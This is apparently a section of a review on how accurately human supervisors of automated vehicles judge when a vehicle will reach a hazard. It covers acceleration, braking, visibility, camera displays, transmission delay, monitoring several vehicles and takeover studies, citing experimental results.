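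The participants made nearly this error, giving the accelerating car about the same estimate as a steady car that disappeared at the same distance and speed. With 3.0 seconds left, the accelerating car was 32 metres away, and a steady car at that distance and speed would have needed 4.2 seconds. Participants judged the steady car almost correctly, so they expected the accelerating car to arrive roughly a second later than it would have.

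Participants may have been able to see that the car was speeding up. Wessels and Oberfeld (2024), in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, put the threshold for noticing acceleration at a change of about 15 to 25% from the initial speed, and this car's speed nearly tripled. In a related experiment with a similar set-up, people recognised the acceleration about 75% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People who notice acceleration that often should correct at least some of their estimates, but seeing it is apparently not enough to make them take it into account.

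The threshold also implies a delay in noticing unintended acceleration. If a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s wrongly begins to accelerate at 2 m/s², its speed has to rise by 2.3 to 3.8 m/s before the change is noticeable, which takes 1.1 to 1.9 seconds. An employee inside the vehicle would also feel the acceleration, which the participants in these experiments could not.

### Feedback

Wessels and colleagues then tried to eliminate the error through training. After a first block of 120 trials, each participant completed 180 trials with feedback. A bar and a number showed how many seconds too early or too late each press had been. A final block of 120 trials had no feedback.

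The average absolute error fell from 1.08 seconds in the first block to 0.57 during feedback, and was 0.69 afterwards. But participants still made the same estimate for accelerating and steady cars at the same distance and speed. They had learned to press earlier whenever a car disappeared far away, however it was moving. As a result, they were less late for the accelerating car, but underestimated the longer times more for the steady car at 28 km/h. Even so, the average absolute error fell for all three types of approach.

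Responding earlier in this way could help a supervisor, because it replaces some late errors with early ones. The benefit may not carry over to other conditions, however, because all the accelerating cars gained speed at the same rate. With 3.0 seconds left and a speed of 28 km/h, an acceleration of 4 m/s² would produce a first-order error of 2.3 seconds instead of 1.2, and a correction learned at the lower rate would remove only part of it. The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. Weeks of training might work better than 180 trials, but Wessels and colleagues did not test this.

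### A light that signals acceleration

Wessels and Oberfeld tried telling people directly that a car was accelerating. Their 26 participants did a similar task with true arrival times of 1.25 to 5.0 seconds. When the cars disappeared, they were travelling at 20.8 or 50.8 km/h and either holding a steady speed or accelerating at 2.0 m/s². In half of the ten blocks, a cyan band of light around the windscreen came on whenever the car accelerated, and the participants knew what it meant.

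Without the light, participants again ignored the acceleration. With it, they gave shorter estimates for accelerating cars than for steady cars at the same distance and speed, and most of the late error disappeared. The improvement was greater at the lower speed, where there was more error to correct. With 5.0 seconds left, the first-order error is 4.3 seconds at 20.8 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 50.8 km/h. At the lower speed, the light also made each person's estimates of accelerating cars more consistent.

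The light showed that the car was accelerating, but not how hard. Participants may have looked more carefully at how the speed was changing, or they may have assumed a typical acceleration from everyday traffic. Wessels and Oberfeld could not tell which, because they used only one acceleration rate, and they propose repeating the experiment with at least two. If people assume a typical rate, the light would help supervisors least when a malfunctioning vehicle accelerates unusually hard.

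### Braking vehicles

A first-order estimate is too short when a vehicle is braking. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this case in the second part of their online experiment. The vehicle approached the white line at 30 mph, then braked to stop exactly at the line. Its deceleration varied from 1.9 to 6.5 m/s², and it disappeared partway through the braking. Participants pressed the space bar when they thought the vehicle would reach the line.

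For a vehicle that stops exactly at the line, the true time is always twice the first-order estimate. Suppose it disappears 20 metres from the line while braking at 1.9 m/s². It is then travelling at 8.7 m/s, so the first-order estimate is 2.3 seconds, but it takes 4.6 seconds to stop. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that people are sensitive to such changes and can update their estimates quickly.

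That seems to contradict the results for accelerating cars, but participants could simply have learned to wait about twice as long as seemed right, without judging the deceleration at all. Every vehicle in this part of the experiment stopped at the line, and it reappeared after each press, so participants could see how far off they had been. Supervisors cannot use this rule, because they do not know in advance whether the vehicle will stop before the hazard, at it or beyond it. Leblond and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did respond too early to decelerating objects.

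### Size and visibility

The size-arrival effect, in which people expect larger objects to arrive sooner, may also explain some of the speed results. In Wessels and Oberfeld's simulations, a slower car with the same time left before arrival was both nearer and larger in the image, so the experiment could not separate the effect of size from that of distance. Gould notes that people also judge smaller vehicles less accurately.

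Hecht and colleagues tested whether poor visibility has a similar effect. In their first experiment, 24 people watched a flat picture, two metres wide, approach through a tunnel for one second. It disappeared 0.8 to 1.2 seconds before it would have reached them. Participants wore blurring lenses in some blocks, while in others a pale, semi-transparent mask reduced the contrast, much as evenly fogged glasses would.

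With clear vision and full contrast, the mean signed error was +0.08 seconds. In the low-contrast blocks, estimates were longer, with a mean error of +0.11 seconds, perhaps because faint objects look slower or farther away. Blur made estimates shorter, and stronger lenses had no further effect. Blur enlarges an object's outline by only 2 to 6%, whereas a size-arrival effect usually requires a difference of 13 to 22% in experiments. Hecht and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the blur and responded more cautiously.

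The second experiment added simulated snow. Twenty-one people judged when an approaching sphere would reach them. The sphere disappeared 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before it would have arrived. Their estimates were on average 0.06 seconds late without snow and 0.05 seconds early with it. Wind direction made no clear difference, so the participants were probably not mistaking the snow's movement for their own.

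These effects are small, and the conditions were milder than real bad weather. The snow never covered the sphere, and the mask dimmed near and far objects equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more. That difference could reverse the result. Hecht and colleagues describe earlier work in which people underestimated speed when contrast was reduced evenly, but overestimated it when contrast fell with distance, as in fog. The low-contrast result therefore probably applies better to cataracts or a dirty windscreen than to fog. The experiments also did not test whether people noticed the object in time, and failing to notice it is probably the greater danger in poor visibility.

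### The observer's own motion

The participants in most of these experiments seemed to be standing still, but a safety operator sees other road users from a moving vehicle. The operator's brain then has to work out how much of the movement in the image comes from the operator's own vehicle and how much comes from the other road user. If it subtracts too little for the vehicle's motion, it attributes some of that motion to the other road user.

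Jörges and Harris (2024), in *The impact of visually simulated self-motion on predicting object motion*, tested arrival-time estimates with 40 people in virtual reality. A ball moved sideways, eight metres in front of the participant, at 4, 5 or 6 m/s. It disappeared after half a second, 0.5 to 0.7 seconds before it would have hit a target, and the participant pressed a key when they thought it would hit. While the ball was visible, the scene sometimes moved as if the participant were travelling sideways at up to 4 m/s, either with the ball or against it.

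In their 2023 protocol, Jörges and Harris predicted that people moving in the opposite direction to the ball would overestimate its speed and so expect it to arrive too early. Participants made the expected timing errors. In a separate test, however, they misjudged the ball's speed only when moving in the opposite direction to it. Jörges and Harris therefore suggest that people use partly different processes to judge speed and arrival time. They also expected participants' motion to make their judgements less consistent, but found little support for this.

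A vehicle changing lanes or turning produces some sideways motion like this, so its supervisor may expect an oncoming cyclist to arrive sooner than they will. During ordinary driving the supervisor mostly moves forwards. Hecht and colleagues cite studies in which an observer's forward motion shortened arrival-time estimates for an approaching object, which would also lead supervisors to intervene early. In both cases the participants saw the motion but did not feel it. People who also feel their own motion may separate it more completely from the movement of other road users.

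### Sound

Leblond and colleagues repeated their approaching-ball test with sound, either alone or together with the picture. The sound was a steady tone that grew louder as the ball approached. The ball started at 30 or 50 m/s, and in half the trials it accelerated at 7 m/s².

| | Mean signed error, steady speed | Mean signed error, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | −0.19 s | +0.27 s |
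| Picture and sound | −0.25 s | +0.21 s |
| Sound only | −0.44 s | −0.08 s |

Adding sound to the picture made people press about 0.06 seconds earlier in both cases, which reduced the error for the accelerating ball and increased it for the steady one. The difference between the two stayed at 0.46 seconds, so the sound did not help people take acceleration into account.

That difference is also larger than acceleration alone should produce. Ignoring the acceleration would have caused an average error of about 0.28 seconds. The accelerating balls were also travelling faster when they disappeared, at 44 or 64 m/s, and the usual effect of speed may account for the rest. Participants also received feedback after every trial, and the steady and accelerating trials were mixed together. If they adopted a compromise between the two, that would explain why they were early for steady balls and late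 for accelerating ones.

Engine noise is more useful than a tone. Wessels and Oberfeld describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the sound of a combustion engine greatly reduced people's tendency to judge that accelerating cars would arrive later than they did. Engine noise changes in character as the engine speeds up, which directly indicates acceleration, whereas Leblond's tone changed only in loudness. In a later experiment, the sound of electric cars helped much less. A supervisor in a quiet electric vehicle, or in a control room without sound, would have little or none of this help.

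### Variable error

Wessels and Oberfeld measured the variable error by showing each participant exactly the same approach ten times. For cars at a steady speed, the standard deviation of a person's estimates was about

0.12 + 0.16 × T′

seconds, where T′ is the person's average estimate. That is 0.44 seconds for an estimate of 2.0 seconds and 0.76 seconds for an estimate of 4.0. It grew slightly faster for accelerating cars.

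This scatter seems to depend more on the length of the interval than on the viewing conditions. In the first experiment by Hecht and colleagues, estimates varied more with 1.2 seconds left than with 0.8, but blur, low contrast and snow had no clear overall effect on the variation.

Extra timing information can reduce the scatter considerably. Bollini and colleagues played listeners either a moving sound, two brief sounds marking the start and midpoint of the route, or a combination in which the moving sound stopped and then briefly returned at the midpoint. In the session with times of 3 to 6 seconds, the standard deviation of listeners' errors was 0.68 seconds for the moving sound, 0.66 for the two brief sounds and 0.41 for the combination. With times of 1 to 2 seconds, the combination reduced it from about 0.16 to 0.09 seconds. These figures include the drift towards the average interval,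 so the scatter for any single interval was smaller.

The figures from Wessels and Oberfeld show how much margin a supervisor might need. Suppose a driver needs 1.0 second to respond and another 1.0 second for hard braking from 15 m/s. If the driver's estimates are right on average and the errors are normally distributed, the driver must act when the hazard seems about 3.3 seconds away to be in time in 98% of cases. The vehicle is then 50 metres from the hazard. Automation that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² can wait until 37.5 metres. The driver would have to intervene before the automation normally begins to brake, and would interrupt many stops it was about to make anyway. The true margin may be smaller, because the scatter in the experiment includes errors in timing the hidden interval.

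### Differences between people

Individuals also differ in their average error. In the session with longer times, Bollini and colleagues' listeners had a mean signed error of −0.003 seconds when they heard the combined sounds, but the standard deviation between listeners was 0.22 seconds. The group mean was close to zero because the errors of listeners who tended to be late offset those of listeners who tended to be early. This averaging doesn't help in a control room if only one person is watching each vehicle.

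Feedback seems to reduce such differences. In the first block of the experiment by Wessels and colleagues, the average error was 1.08 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.70 that presumably reflects differences between participants. The standard deviation fell to 0.10 during the feedback and rose to only 0.22 afterwards. An employer could therefore measure each supervisor's habitual error and probably correct much of it.

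Nearly everyone, however, makes the error caused by acceleration. In the picture-only trials of Leblond and colleagues, the signed error was 0.46 seconds higher for the accelerating ball than for the steady ball. The effect size they report implies that this difference had a standard deviation of only about 0.08 seconds between participants, so choosing the best performers would barely reduce the error.

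### Which errors delay an intervention

In these experiments, people overestimated the time left, which would delay an intervention, mainly when the vehicle was accelerating. Those errors were a second or more. People also overestimated the time left, but by less, when the vehicle was travelling fast, when the hazard was small or faint, or when the time left was shorter than in most recent cases. A moderate increase in speed caused an error of about 0.1 seconds, and low contrast caused a smaller one. Several of these conditions could occur together, for example if a vehicle wrongly speeds up on a fast road towards a stopped motorcycle. None of the experiments measured such a combination, so it is unclear whether the errors would add up.

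People are likely to underestimate arrival time, and so intervene earlier, when the vehicle approaches slowly and steadily with several seconds to spare, when the hazard is large, and when their vision is blurred or light snow is falling. Adding an approach sound also makes them respond slightly earlier. Braking probably shortens estimates the most, because someone who ignores the deceleration of a vehicle that will stop exactly at the hazard expects it to arrive in half the true time.

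## Estimates made through cameras, with delay or across several vehicles

A supervisor in a control room sees the road on a screen, a fraction of a second late, and may be watching several vehicles at once. These conditions can affect estimates of when a vehicle will reach a hazard. Researchers have measured such estimates on small screens and for two objects at once. Studies of remote operators have generally recorded other things, such as collisions, reaction times or how well people understood the situation.

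### What a camera and a screen change

A screen often shows the road smaller than it would look through the windscreen. If everything appears at half its natural size, the angle that a stopped car fills and the rate at which that angle grows both halve, so their ratio, tau, is still 4.0 seconds. But the supervisor notices the growth later. With a threshold of 0.003 radians per second, it becomes noticeable at about 67 metres instead of 95, or 4.5 seconds before contact instead of 6.3. Image size also becomes a misleading guide to distance, because a car 60 metres away looks as small as one normally does at 120.

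Enlarging the picture solves both problems, but on a screen of a given size it narrows the field of view, which can hide a hazard completely. When two road users are on course to collide at steady speeds, each stays in the same direction as seen from the other. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s across the path of a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s stays about 18 degrees to one side of straight ahead until they collide. A forward camera with a 33-degree view covers only 16.5 degrees on each side, so it would not show the cyclist. A 67-degree view would show the cyclist in this case, but not if the vehicle were also travelling at 5 m/s, because the cyclist would then be at 45 degrees.

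Resolution limits how finely the screen can show an image growing. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree view, the stopped car 60 metres ahead is 19 pixels wide and grows by about 5 pixels per second. At half the resolution, it is 10 pixels wide and takes about 0.4 seconds to grow by one pixel.

A single camera also removes some depth cues. Both eyes see the same flat picture, and moving one's head doesn't shift near objects against far ones. These cues work best at short range, so losing them probably affects a remote driver parking a vehicle more than a supervisor judging a car 60 metres away.

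Being unable to feel the vehicle's motion may matter more. People inside a vehicle feel it begin to brake, but a remote supervisor has to see its speed change. If braking, like acceleration, becomes noticeable only after the speed has changed by 15 to 25%, a remote supervisor watching a vehicle brake at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s will not notice until 0.8 to 1.3 seconds after braking begins.

### Estimates from small monitors

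Some cars now have cameras and monitors instead of door mirrors. In *Wider is better but sharper is not*, Bernhard, Klem and colleagues (2021) tested how the picture on such a monitor affects judgements of the traffic behind.

Their first experiment tested only distance judgements. Fifty-one people saw photographs of a car parked 10 to 60 metres away and estimated how far away it was. They underestimated the distance by 19.6% on average. The researchers narrowed the field of view by cropping the photographs without enlarging them, so the car's image stayed the same size. Estimates fell by about 3 metres when the field of view narrowed from 67 to 50 degrees, and by about 3 more when it narrowed to 33. This may be because people gauge distance along the road surface, starting from the part nearest to them, and a narrow view cuts that part off.

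The second experiment measured time to contact. Thirty-five licensed drivers watched a car come up from behind at 8 to 20 m/s on a seven-inch monitor 60 centimetres away. The car disappeared after 1.5 seconds, when it was 0.5 to 2.5 seconds from a red line on the road, and participants pressed a key when they thought it would reach the line. They pressed 0.17 seconds too late on average, an overestimate of 11%. Bernhard and colleagues think the small picture is the most likely cause of the overestimate. By contrast, if people timed an approach by dividing distance by speed, underestimating the distance by 20% would make 4.0 seconds seem like 3.2. Bernhard and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly, because the people, pictures and screens all differed.

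Nearly all of the overestimate came from the cars that were farther away, which were also faster. The true times averaged 1.5 seconds for both groups of cars, but participants' estimates averaged 1.55 seconds for the nearer, slower cars and 1.79 seconds for the farther, faster ones.

Image sharpness had little effect on the estimates. Reducing the picture from 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to 480 × 270 made no clear difference. Even lower resolutions made the estimates shorter, and simulated dirt on the lens shortened them very slightly, from 1.69 seconds to 1.65. Neither the resolution nor the dirt made people clearly less consistent. Participants may have responded more cautiously when they could not see well, as Hecht and colleagues suggested about blurred vision. Coarse pixels also made the car's image about 13% larger, so a size-arrival effect may have contributed.

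These participants were waiting for a bright yellow car on an otherwise empty road, whereas a remote operator first has to notice the obstacle, which a poor picture can make harder. Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, studied people operating road vehicles remotely through video, which systems compress more heavily when the mobile network is weak. They expected poor image quality to affect reaction times to moving obstacles, and found that it significantly affected performance. They did not ask operators to estimate when the vehicle would reach the obstacle. The two findings are compatible, because a blurred obstacle may be harder to notice but seem more urgent once noticed. Responding 0.04 seconds earlier, as people did with the simulated dirt, would offset only a small delay in noticing the obstacle.

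### Changing the displayed size

A screen can also be designed to show objects at the wrong size. In *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels (2023) tried to use the size-arrival effect to cancel the error people make with accelerating cars. They enlarged the cars on the screen so that people would expect them to arrive sooner.

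In the first experiment, 18 students watched a picture 22 centimetres wide on their own computers at home. A car approached from behind for two seconds and disappeared 1, 2 or 3 seconds before it would have reached a line just behind the participant's parked car. When it disappeared, it was travelling at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, either at a steady speed or accelerating at 3 m/s². The steady cars were normal size, 1.5 times as large or three times as large throughout. Some of the accelerating cars tripled in size as they approached, either suddenly or gradually. The table's errors for steady cars are the average estimates minus the average true time of 2.0 seconds.

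| Car's speed | Displayed size | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Normal | +0.87 s |
| Steady | 1.5 times normal | +0.73 s |
| Steady | 3 times normal | +0.40 s |
| Accelerating | Normal | +1.70 s |
| Accelerating | Suddenly tripled | +0.62 s |
| Accelerating | Gradually tripled | +0.03 s |

Gradual enlargement removed almost all of the average error, but partly by coincidence. Ignoring the acceleration would have caused an average error of only 0.57 seconds, but participants also pressed 0.87 seconds late for normal-sized cars moving at a constant speed, perhaps because the picture was small. Tripling the size happened to offset both errors. The same enlargement would probably make people press too early if they judged constant-speed cars accurately, as the headset users did in the experiment by Wessels and colleagues.

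Some participants said that the car seemed to grow without moving. In the second experiment, with 44 students, the car therefore kept a steady speed for half a second before it began to accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². It disappeared 30 to 60 metres away. When the cars stayed the same size, participants gave accelerating, braking and steady cars nearly the same estimates, which again suggests that they ignored the change in speed. Estimates became shorter when accelerating cars gradually tripled in size, and longer when braking cars shrank to a third of their size.

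Wögerbauer and colleagues count both as successful compensation, but the result for braking cars is doubtful. The steady cars needed 2.4 seconds on average to arrive, and participants estimated 3.2. The braking cars needed 2.9 seconds. If participants also estimated about 3.2 seconds for those, their estimates were already slightly late, and the shrinking image made them later.

The method's software also needs the acceleration and the object's true size. Wögerbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail for a large truck that appears after a series of small cars. They did not test a moving observer, so it is unclear whether enlarging a stopped car would help a supervisor whose own vehicle was wrongly speeding up.

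### What a delayed picture shows

When a camera picture is 300 milliseconds old, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s has travelled 4.5 metres since it was taken. If the picture shows a stopped car 60 metres ahead, the vehicle is actually 55.5 metres from the car and, at that speed, will reach it in 3.7 seconds instead of 4.0.

At any steady speed, the error in time equals the delay. The error in position grows with speed, and with a 300-millisecond delay it reaches 9 metres at 30 m/s. A moving hazard is also in the wrong place on the screen. In 300 milliseconds, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 1.5 metres and may be in the vehicle's path while the picture still shows them beside it.

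A constant delay shifts every estimate by the same amount, so a supervisor who knows about it can allow for it, but they can't do this if the delay varies unpredictably. At 15 m/s, a delay that varies between 100 and 500 milliseconds leaves the vehicle's position uncertain by 6 metres. Even so, the variation adds little to the scatter in people's own estimates, which Wessels and Oberfeld put at about 0.76 seconds for an estimate of 4.0 seconds. If the delay has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the total scatter rises only to 0.77 seconds. For someone deciding when to press a stop button, the average delay therefore matters more than its variation. Steering is different, because a remote driver continually corrects the vehicle's path and sees the result of each correction late.

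Delay also makes it harder to judge whether the automation will handle the hazard itself. In the opening example, a supervisor who waits to see whether the vehicle will brake comfortably has 2.5 seconds left when the braking should begin. Motional's delays of 300 milliseconds for the picture and 80 milliseconds for the command reduce the usable time to 2.1 seconds.

### Experiments with delay

Many people do not notice a delay, so they cannot allow for it. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) compared what people said after driving with different delays in four Swedish experiments. In three of them, 114 people drove a simulator through a town and along a faster country road, where they met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The shortest delay was 74 or 89 milliseconds, depending on the simulator. Two of these three experiments also used delays of about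 190 and 290 milliseconds, and the third also used a delay of 239 milliseconds.

The researchers told 26 participants how long the delay was. Of the other 88, only three said they felt or believed the delay had changed, and two of those competed in online racing. Others noticed a difference but blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or tiredness. Some people in both groups thought their lap with the longest delay had been their best.

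According to Jernberg and Andersson, people who did not know about the delay drove about as well as those who did, and adapted their driving to the same extent. This is mildly reassuring, but the hazards appeared in the same places on every lap, and one participant admitted to braking wherever a car had come out before. Drivers who slow down in advance don't have to judge how soon they will reach a hazard, so the findings are weak evidence of how people would handle an unexpected one.

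In the fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory remotely drove a real vehicle on a test track near Stockholm's Arlanda airport. The total delay was 155, 295 or 495 milliseconds. Most noticed a change at the longest delay, although one noticed no difference between the laps. The track had no other traffic, and tasks such as slalom and reverse parking required control more than anticipation. The simulators had recorded reaction times and collisions, and the vehicle recorded its speed and position. Neither the simulator drivers nor these 18 people estimated when they would reach something.

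Earlier studies disagree on how much delay is acceptable. Jernberg and Andersson cite findings that delays above 170 milliseconds harm performance, that skilled operators can manage 300, and that 500 is acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Results for steering at low speed are a poor guide to a supervisor's emergency stop, because a delay of 500 milliseconds takes up an eighth of the time available in the opening example.

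Remote operators working with delay have to judge how far the vehicle has moved since the picture was taken, so people with a better sense of time might cope better. *Temporal Sensitivity and Latency During Teleoperation* describes a test of this idea. Participants first estimated how long images stayed on a screen, up to two seconds. They then steered a virtual cube, 1.2 metres wide, along routes with 4 to 10 metres of clearance, under different delays. In an earlier study with a radio-controlled car, people's sense of time had predicted their performance. In this experiment, sense of time changed how delay affected completion times and the length of each movement, but not always in the direction the researchers had predicted. Selecting remote supervisors by testing their sense of time would therefore be premature. The experiment measured estimates of duration and errors in movement, but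 not estimates of arrival time.

### Where the camera is

Remote supervisors can watch from viewpoints other than the driver's. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, a 2026 German Aerospace Center (DLR) study by Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, compared the driver's view with one from behind and above the vehicle and one from straight overhead.

Thirty-seven people acted as remote assistants for an automated shuttle bus. The bus had stopped at a simulated city junction because it was not receiving the traffic-light signal, and it needed permission to turn left. Participants watched for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pressed a button to start the turn. Cars approached at 40 km/h, and cyclists and pedestrians were also present. In half of the trials, fog reduced visibility to 25 metres. In half, the screen showed boxes around the relevant road users, based on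 data from the vehicle's other sensors.

Camera position had no clear overall effect on collisions, on the distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle or on participants' understanding of the situation. People decided slightly faster with the bird's-eye view than with the third-person view, but it is uncertain which camera was which. The paper's text defines the bird's-eye view as the one from overhead and the third-person view as the one from behind. Its list of camera settings reverses these, with the "third-person" camera pointing straight down from 30 metres and the "bird's-eye" camera 7 metres up. The third-person view also did worst in fog without boxes, which would make sense if that camera was 30 metres up and visibility was 25 metres.

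Fog and the boxes had much clearer effects. Fog increased collisions and made people start the turn with oncoming vehicles closer, but with the boxes, results in fog were similar to those in clear weather. At 40 km/h, a vehicle that emerges from fog 25 metres away arrives in 2.3 seconds, so participants without boxes could not see whether a gap was long enough for a turn that took longer. People took longer to decide with the boxes but had fewer collisions. Schrank and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between speed and safety, and advise against giving remote operators urgent tasks or time limits.

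To choose a gap, participants had to judge when the next vehicle would arrive. The experiment recorded only their decision and its result, so a participant who collided may have misjudged the time or not seen the other vehicle.

### Timing two objects at once

People watching two hazards may have to judge when each will arrive. Daneshi, Azarnoush and colleagues (2019), in *Drift-diffusion explains response variability and capacity for tracking objects*, tested how 18 students made such judgments. A ball crossed a screen at 2, 4 or 6 cm/s and disappeared behind a cover after 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a key when they thought it had reached a line marked on the cover. In the second part, two balls moved along parallel tracks at different speeds and disappeared together, and they pressed the key once for each ball.

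Adding a second ball did not make the average estimates worse. With one ball, people pressed 0.22 seconds too early. With two, they were 0.05 seconds early for the first to arrive and 0.11 seconds late for the second, and neither error differed reliably from zero. However, everyone did the one-ball part first, so practice may have helped. Participants differed from each other about twice as much with two balls. The standard deviation of their average errors rose from 0.15 seconds to 0.30 for the first ball to arrive and 0.34 for the second.

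The clearest cost was that the two errors went together. People who pressed too late for the first ball tended to press too late for the second, with a correlation of 0.45. Daneshi and colleagues explain this by assuming that people time both balls with the same imprecise internal clock. After t seconds the clock reads

X(t) = t + noise,

where the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t. A person presses the key each time the clock reaches the estimated arrival time of one of the balls. If T₁ and T₂ are the times of the two presses, a shared clock implies

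Var(T₂ − T₁) = Var(T₂) − Var(T₁),

because both presses contain the noise that built up before the first. With two independent clocks, the variances would add up instead. The measured value was close to the prediction for a shared clock, and the model attributed about 82% of the noise to a common source.

Suppose two hazards are 2.0 and 4.0 seconds away, and the estimates have standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.76 seconds, as in the measurements by Wessels and Oberfeld. The estimated interval between the two arrivals would have a standard deviation of 0.88 seconds with separate clocks and 0.62 seconds with a shared clock. Sharing a clock makes it easier to judge which hazard comes first, or whether a pedestrian will be clear before the vehicle arrives. But it also means that a supervisor who is late for one hazard will probably be late for the other.

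Daneshi and colleagues link their result to earlier experiments, several of them by Baurès and colleagues, in which an error in judging when the first object would arrive affected the estimate for the next. Some of those experiments found larger average errors, perhaps because the objects were visible for only 0.8 seconds. Daneshi and colleagues left three or more objects to future research, so their results do not show how much each added object worsens the estimates. The balls in their study also disappeared at the same moment, whereas hazards in front of different vehicles would appear at different times. A supervisor who can see the hazards throughout also relies less on an internal clock.

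### Supervising several vehicles

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. Much of the disagreement arises because many studies combined watching the vehicles with helping them, tasks that can take very different amounts of time. Shoffner and Feng (2024), in *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, remarked that remote operators may well have to watch more than one vehicle for practical reasons, and called their study an initial look at the subject.

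In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University had 24 participants monitor simulated vehicles driving around a version of Coventry. Participants decided which vehicles needed help and handed those over to an imaginary colleague, so they never had to provide the help themselves. They understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often handed over vehicles that did not need help.

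Bogg and Birrell (2026) described the set-up in more detail in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*. Each participant watched three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute sessions, on a 50-inch screen divided into equal parts. Each part showed the video from one vehicle, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a message giving the reason. The border usually turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. Situations designed to prompt a handover occurred about once every 10 minutes per vehicle, or roughly once every two minutes with five vehicles and nearly once a minute with nine.

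The abstract of Coventry University's study reports that people could temporarily manage up to nine vehicles without performing significantly worse, but the university's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine and that one person can safely monitor up to five. Both could be true, because with 24 participants even a large average drop may not be statistically significant. The abstract is more careful, but the lack of a significant drop is not evidence that watching nine vehicles is safe.

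Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to the press release. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 195 metres in that time, but the delay was much less serious in the experiment because participants were looking for vehicles that had already stopped or got stuck. If the researchers timed responses from the moment a vehicle stopped, participants may have spent some of the 13 seconds waiting for the amber border. The figure is therefore not a suitable value for the response time R in an emergency.

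Participants also relied heavily on the vehicles' signals. They handed a vehicle over 92% of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to step in, whether or not it needed help. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers, which lasted 45 seconds on average, accounted for more than half of the needless handovers. During one vehicle's last stop in each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber border. Participants then stepped in more often, both when help was needed and when it was not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The border may have reassured participants that the vehicle had detected the situation.

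The experiment measured awareness, decisions and response times, but participants never had to judge when a moving vehicle would reach a hazard. They monitored how long a vehicle had been stationary, using an on-screen timer. The range of five to seven vehicles therefore applies to noticing stuck vehicles, and a supervisor could probably monitor far fewer for silent failures at speed.

A simple calculation suggests how many vehicles one supervisor can watch. Suppose the supervisor looks at each vehicle for one second in turn, and one vehicle fails to react to a stopped car 4.0 seconds ahead. Responding and braking hard take 2.0 seconds in total, so the supervisor has to look at that vehicle within 2.0 seconds. With three vehicles the supervisor always does, although sometimes only just in time. With five, the supervisor looks in time in 60% of cases, and with nine, in 33%. The calculation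 assumes that there is no transmission delay and that the supervisor recognises the danger at first glance, so the real figures would be lower unless an alert directed the supervisor to the right screen.

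## Experiments with supervisors in the driver's seat

Researchers use simulators and test tracks to record when drivers supervising an automated car notice a hazard and when they steer or brake. In the experiments in this section, researchers did not ask drivers to estimate how many seconds were left before the car reached the hazard.

A late action does not by itself show that the driver misjudged the time left before reaching the hazard. Suppose a driver needs 1.0 second to respond, and the brake pedal moves with 2.0 seconds left. The response began with 3.0 seconds left, but the recording would be the same in any of three cases. The driver may have planned to start responding at 3.0 seconds and judged that moment correctly, planned to start at 4.0 seconds and overestimated the time left by 1.0 second, or noticed the hazard only at 3.0 seconds and braked without estimating the time.

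### What drivers know after looking up

A Level 3 driver who looks up from a phone has to find the other vehicles before judging when any of them will arrive. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured how long finding them takes. Thirty-four people watched animated clips, each 1 to 20 seconds long, from the viewpoint of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. Their car travelled at 28 m/s with four or six cars around it, and three mirrors showed the traffic behind. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a map view as they were at the final moment and marked each one as slower than their own, equally fast or faster.

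Participants could tell which lanes the cars were in after 3 seconds. Their estimates of the number of cars did not reliably improve beyond 7 seconds, nor did their estimates of the cars' positions beyond 12. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. The speed error was smaller for the longer clip in 23 of 24 pairs of clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times.

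This is probably because one glance can show where a car is, but judging its speed takes a longer look or a second glance. Participants switched between the mirrors often at first and less often later, which suggests that they located the cars before watching individual ones.

A driver who knows only another car's position can't work out when or where their own will reach it, as in the earlier example of the slow truck. Recognising a stopped car should take much less than 20 seconds, because every car in the clips was travelling within 2.5 m/s of the participant's own speed. At a closing speed of 2.5 m/s, and with the usual looming threshold, the image of a car ahead does not visibly grow until it is within about 39 metres. But the participants were alert, had no other task and knew they would have to rebuild the scene, so Lu and colleagues think that drivers of real automated cars may need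 longer.

A later experiment, *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), added a hazard. Thirty-two people watched 28 clips filmed from a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h. Sixteen of the clips ended with a stationary car 19 to 22 metres ahead, which the participant's car would have hit in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, too soon for it to stop. After each clip, participants chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or leave the automation in control, and then rebuilt the scene.

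After hazard clips, participants almost always saw that they had to act. They chose some action in 480 of the 498 answers they gave within the time limit, but the right action in only 388 (78%). They did poorly after one-second clips, but lengthening the clips from 3 to 9 seconds helped little, presumably because it became clear only near the end of the clip which neighbouring lanes were blocked.

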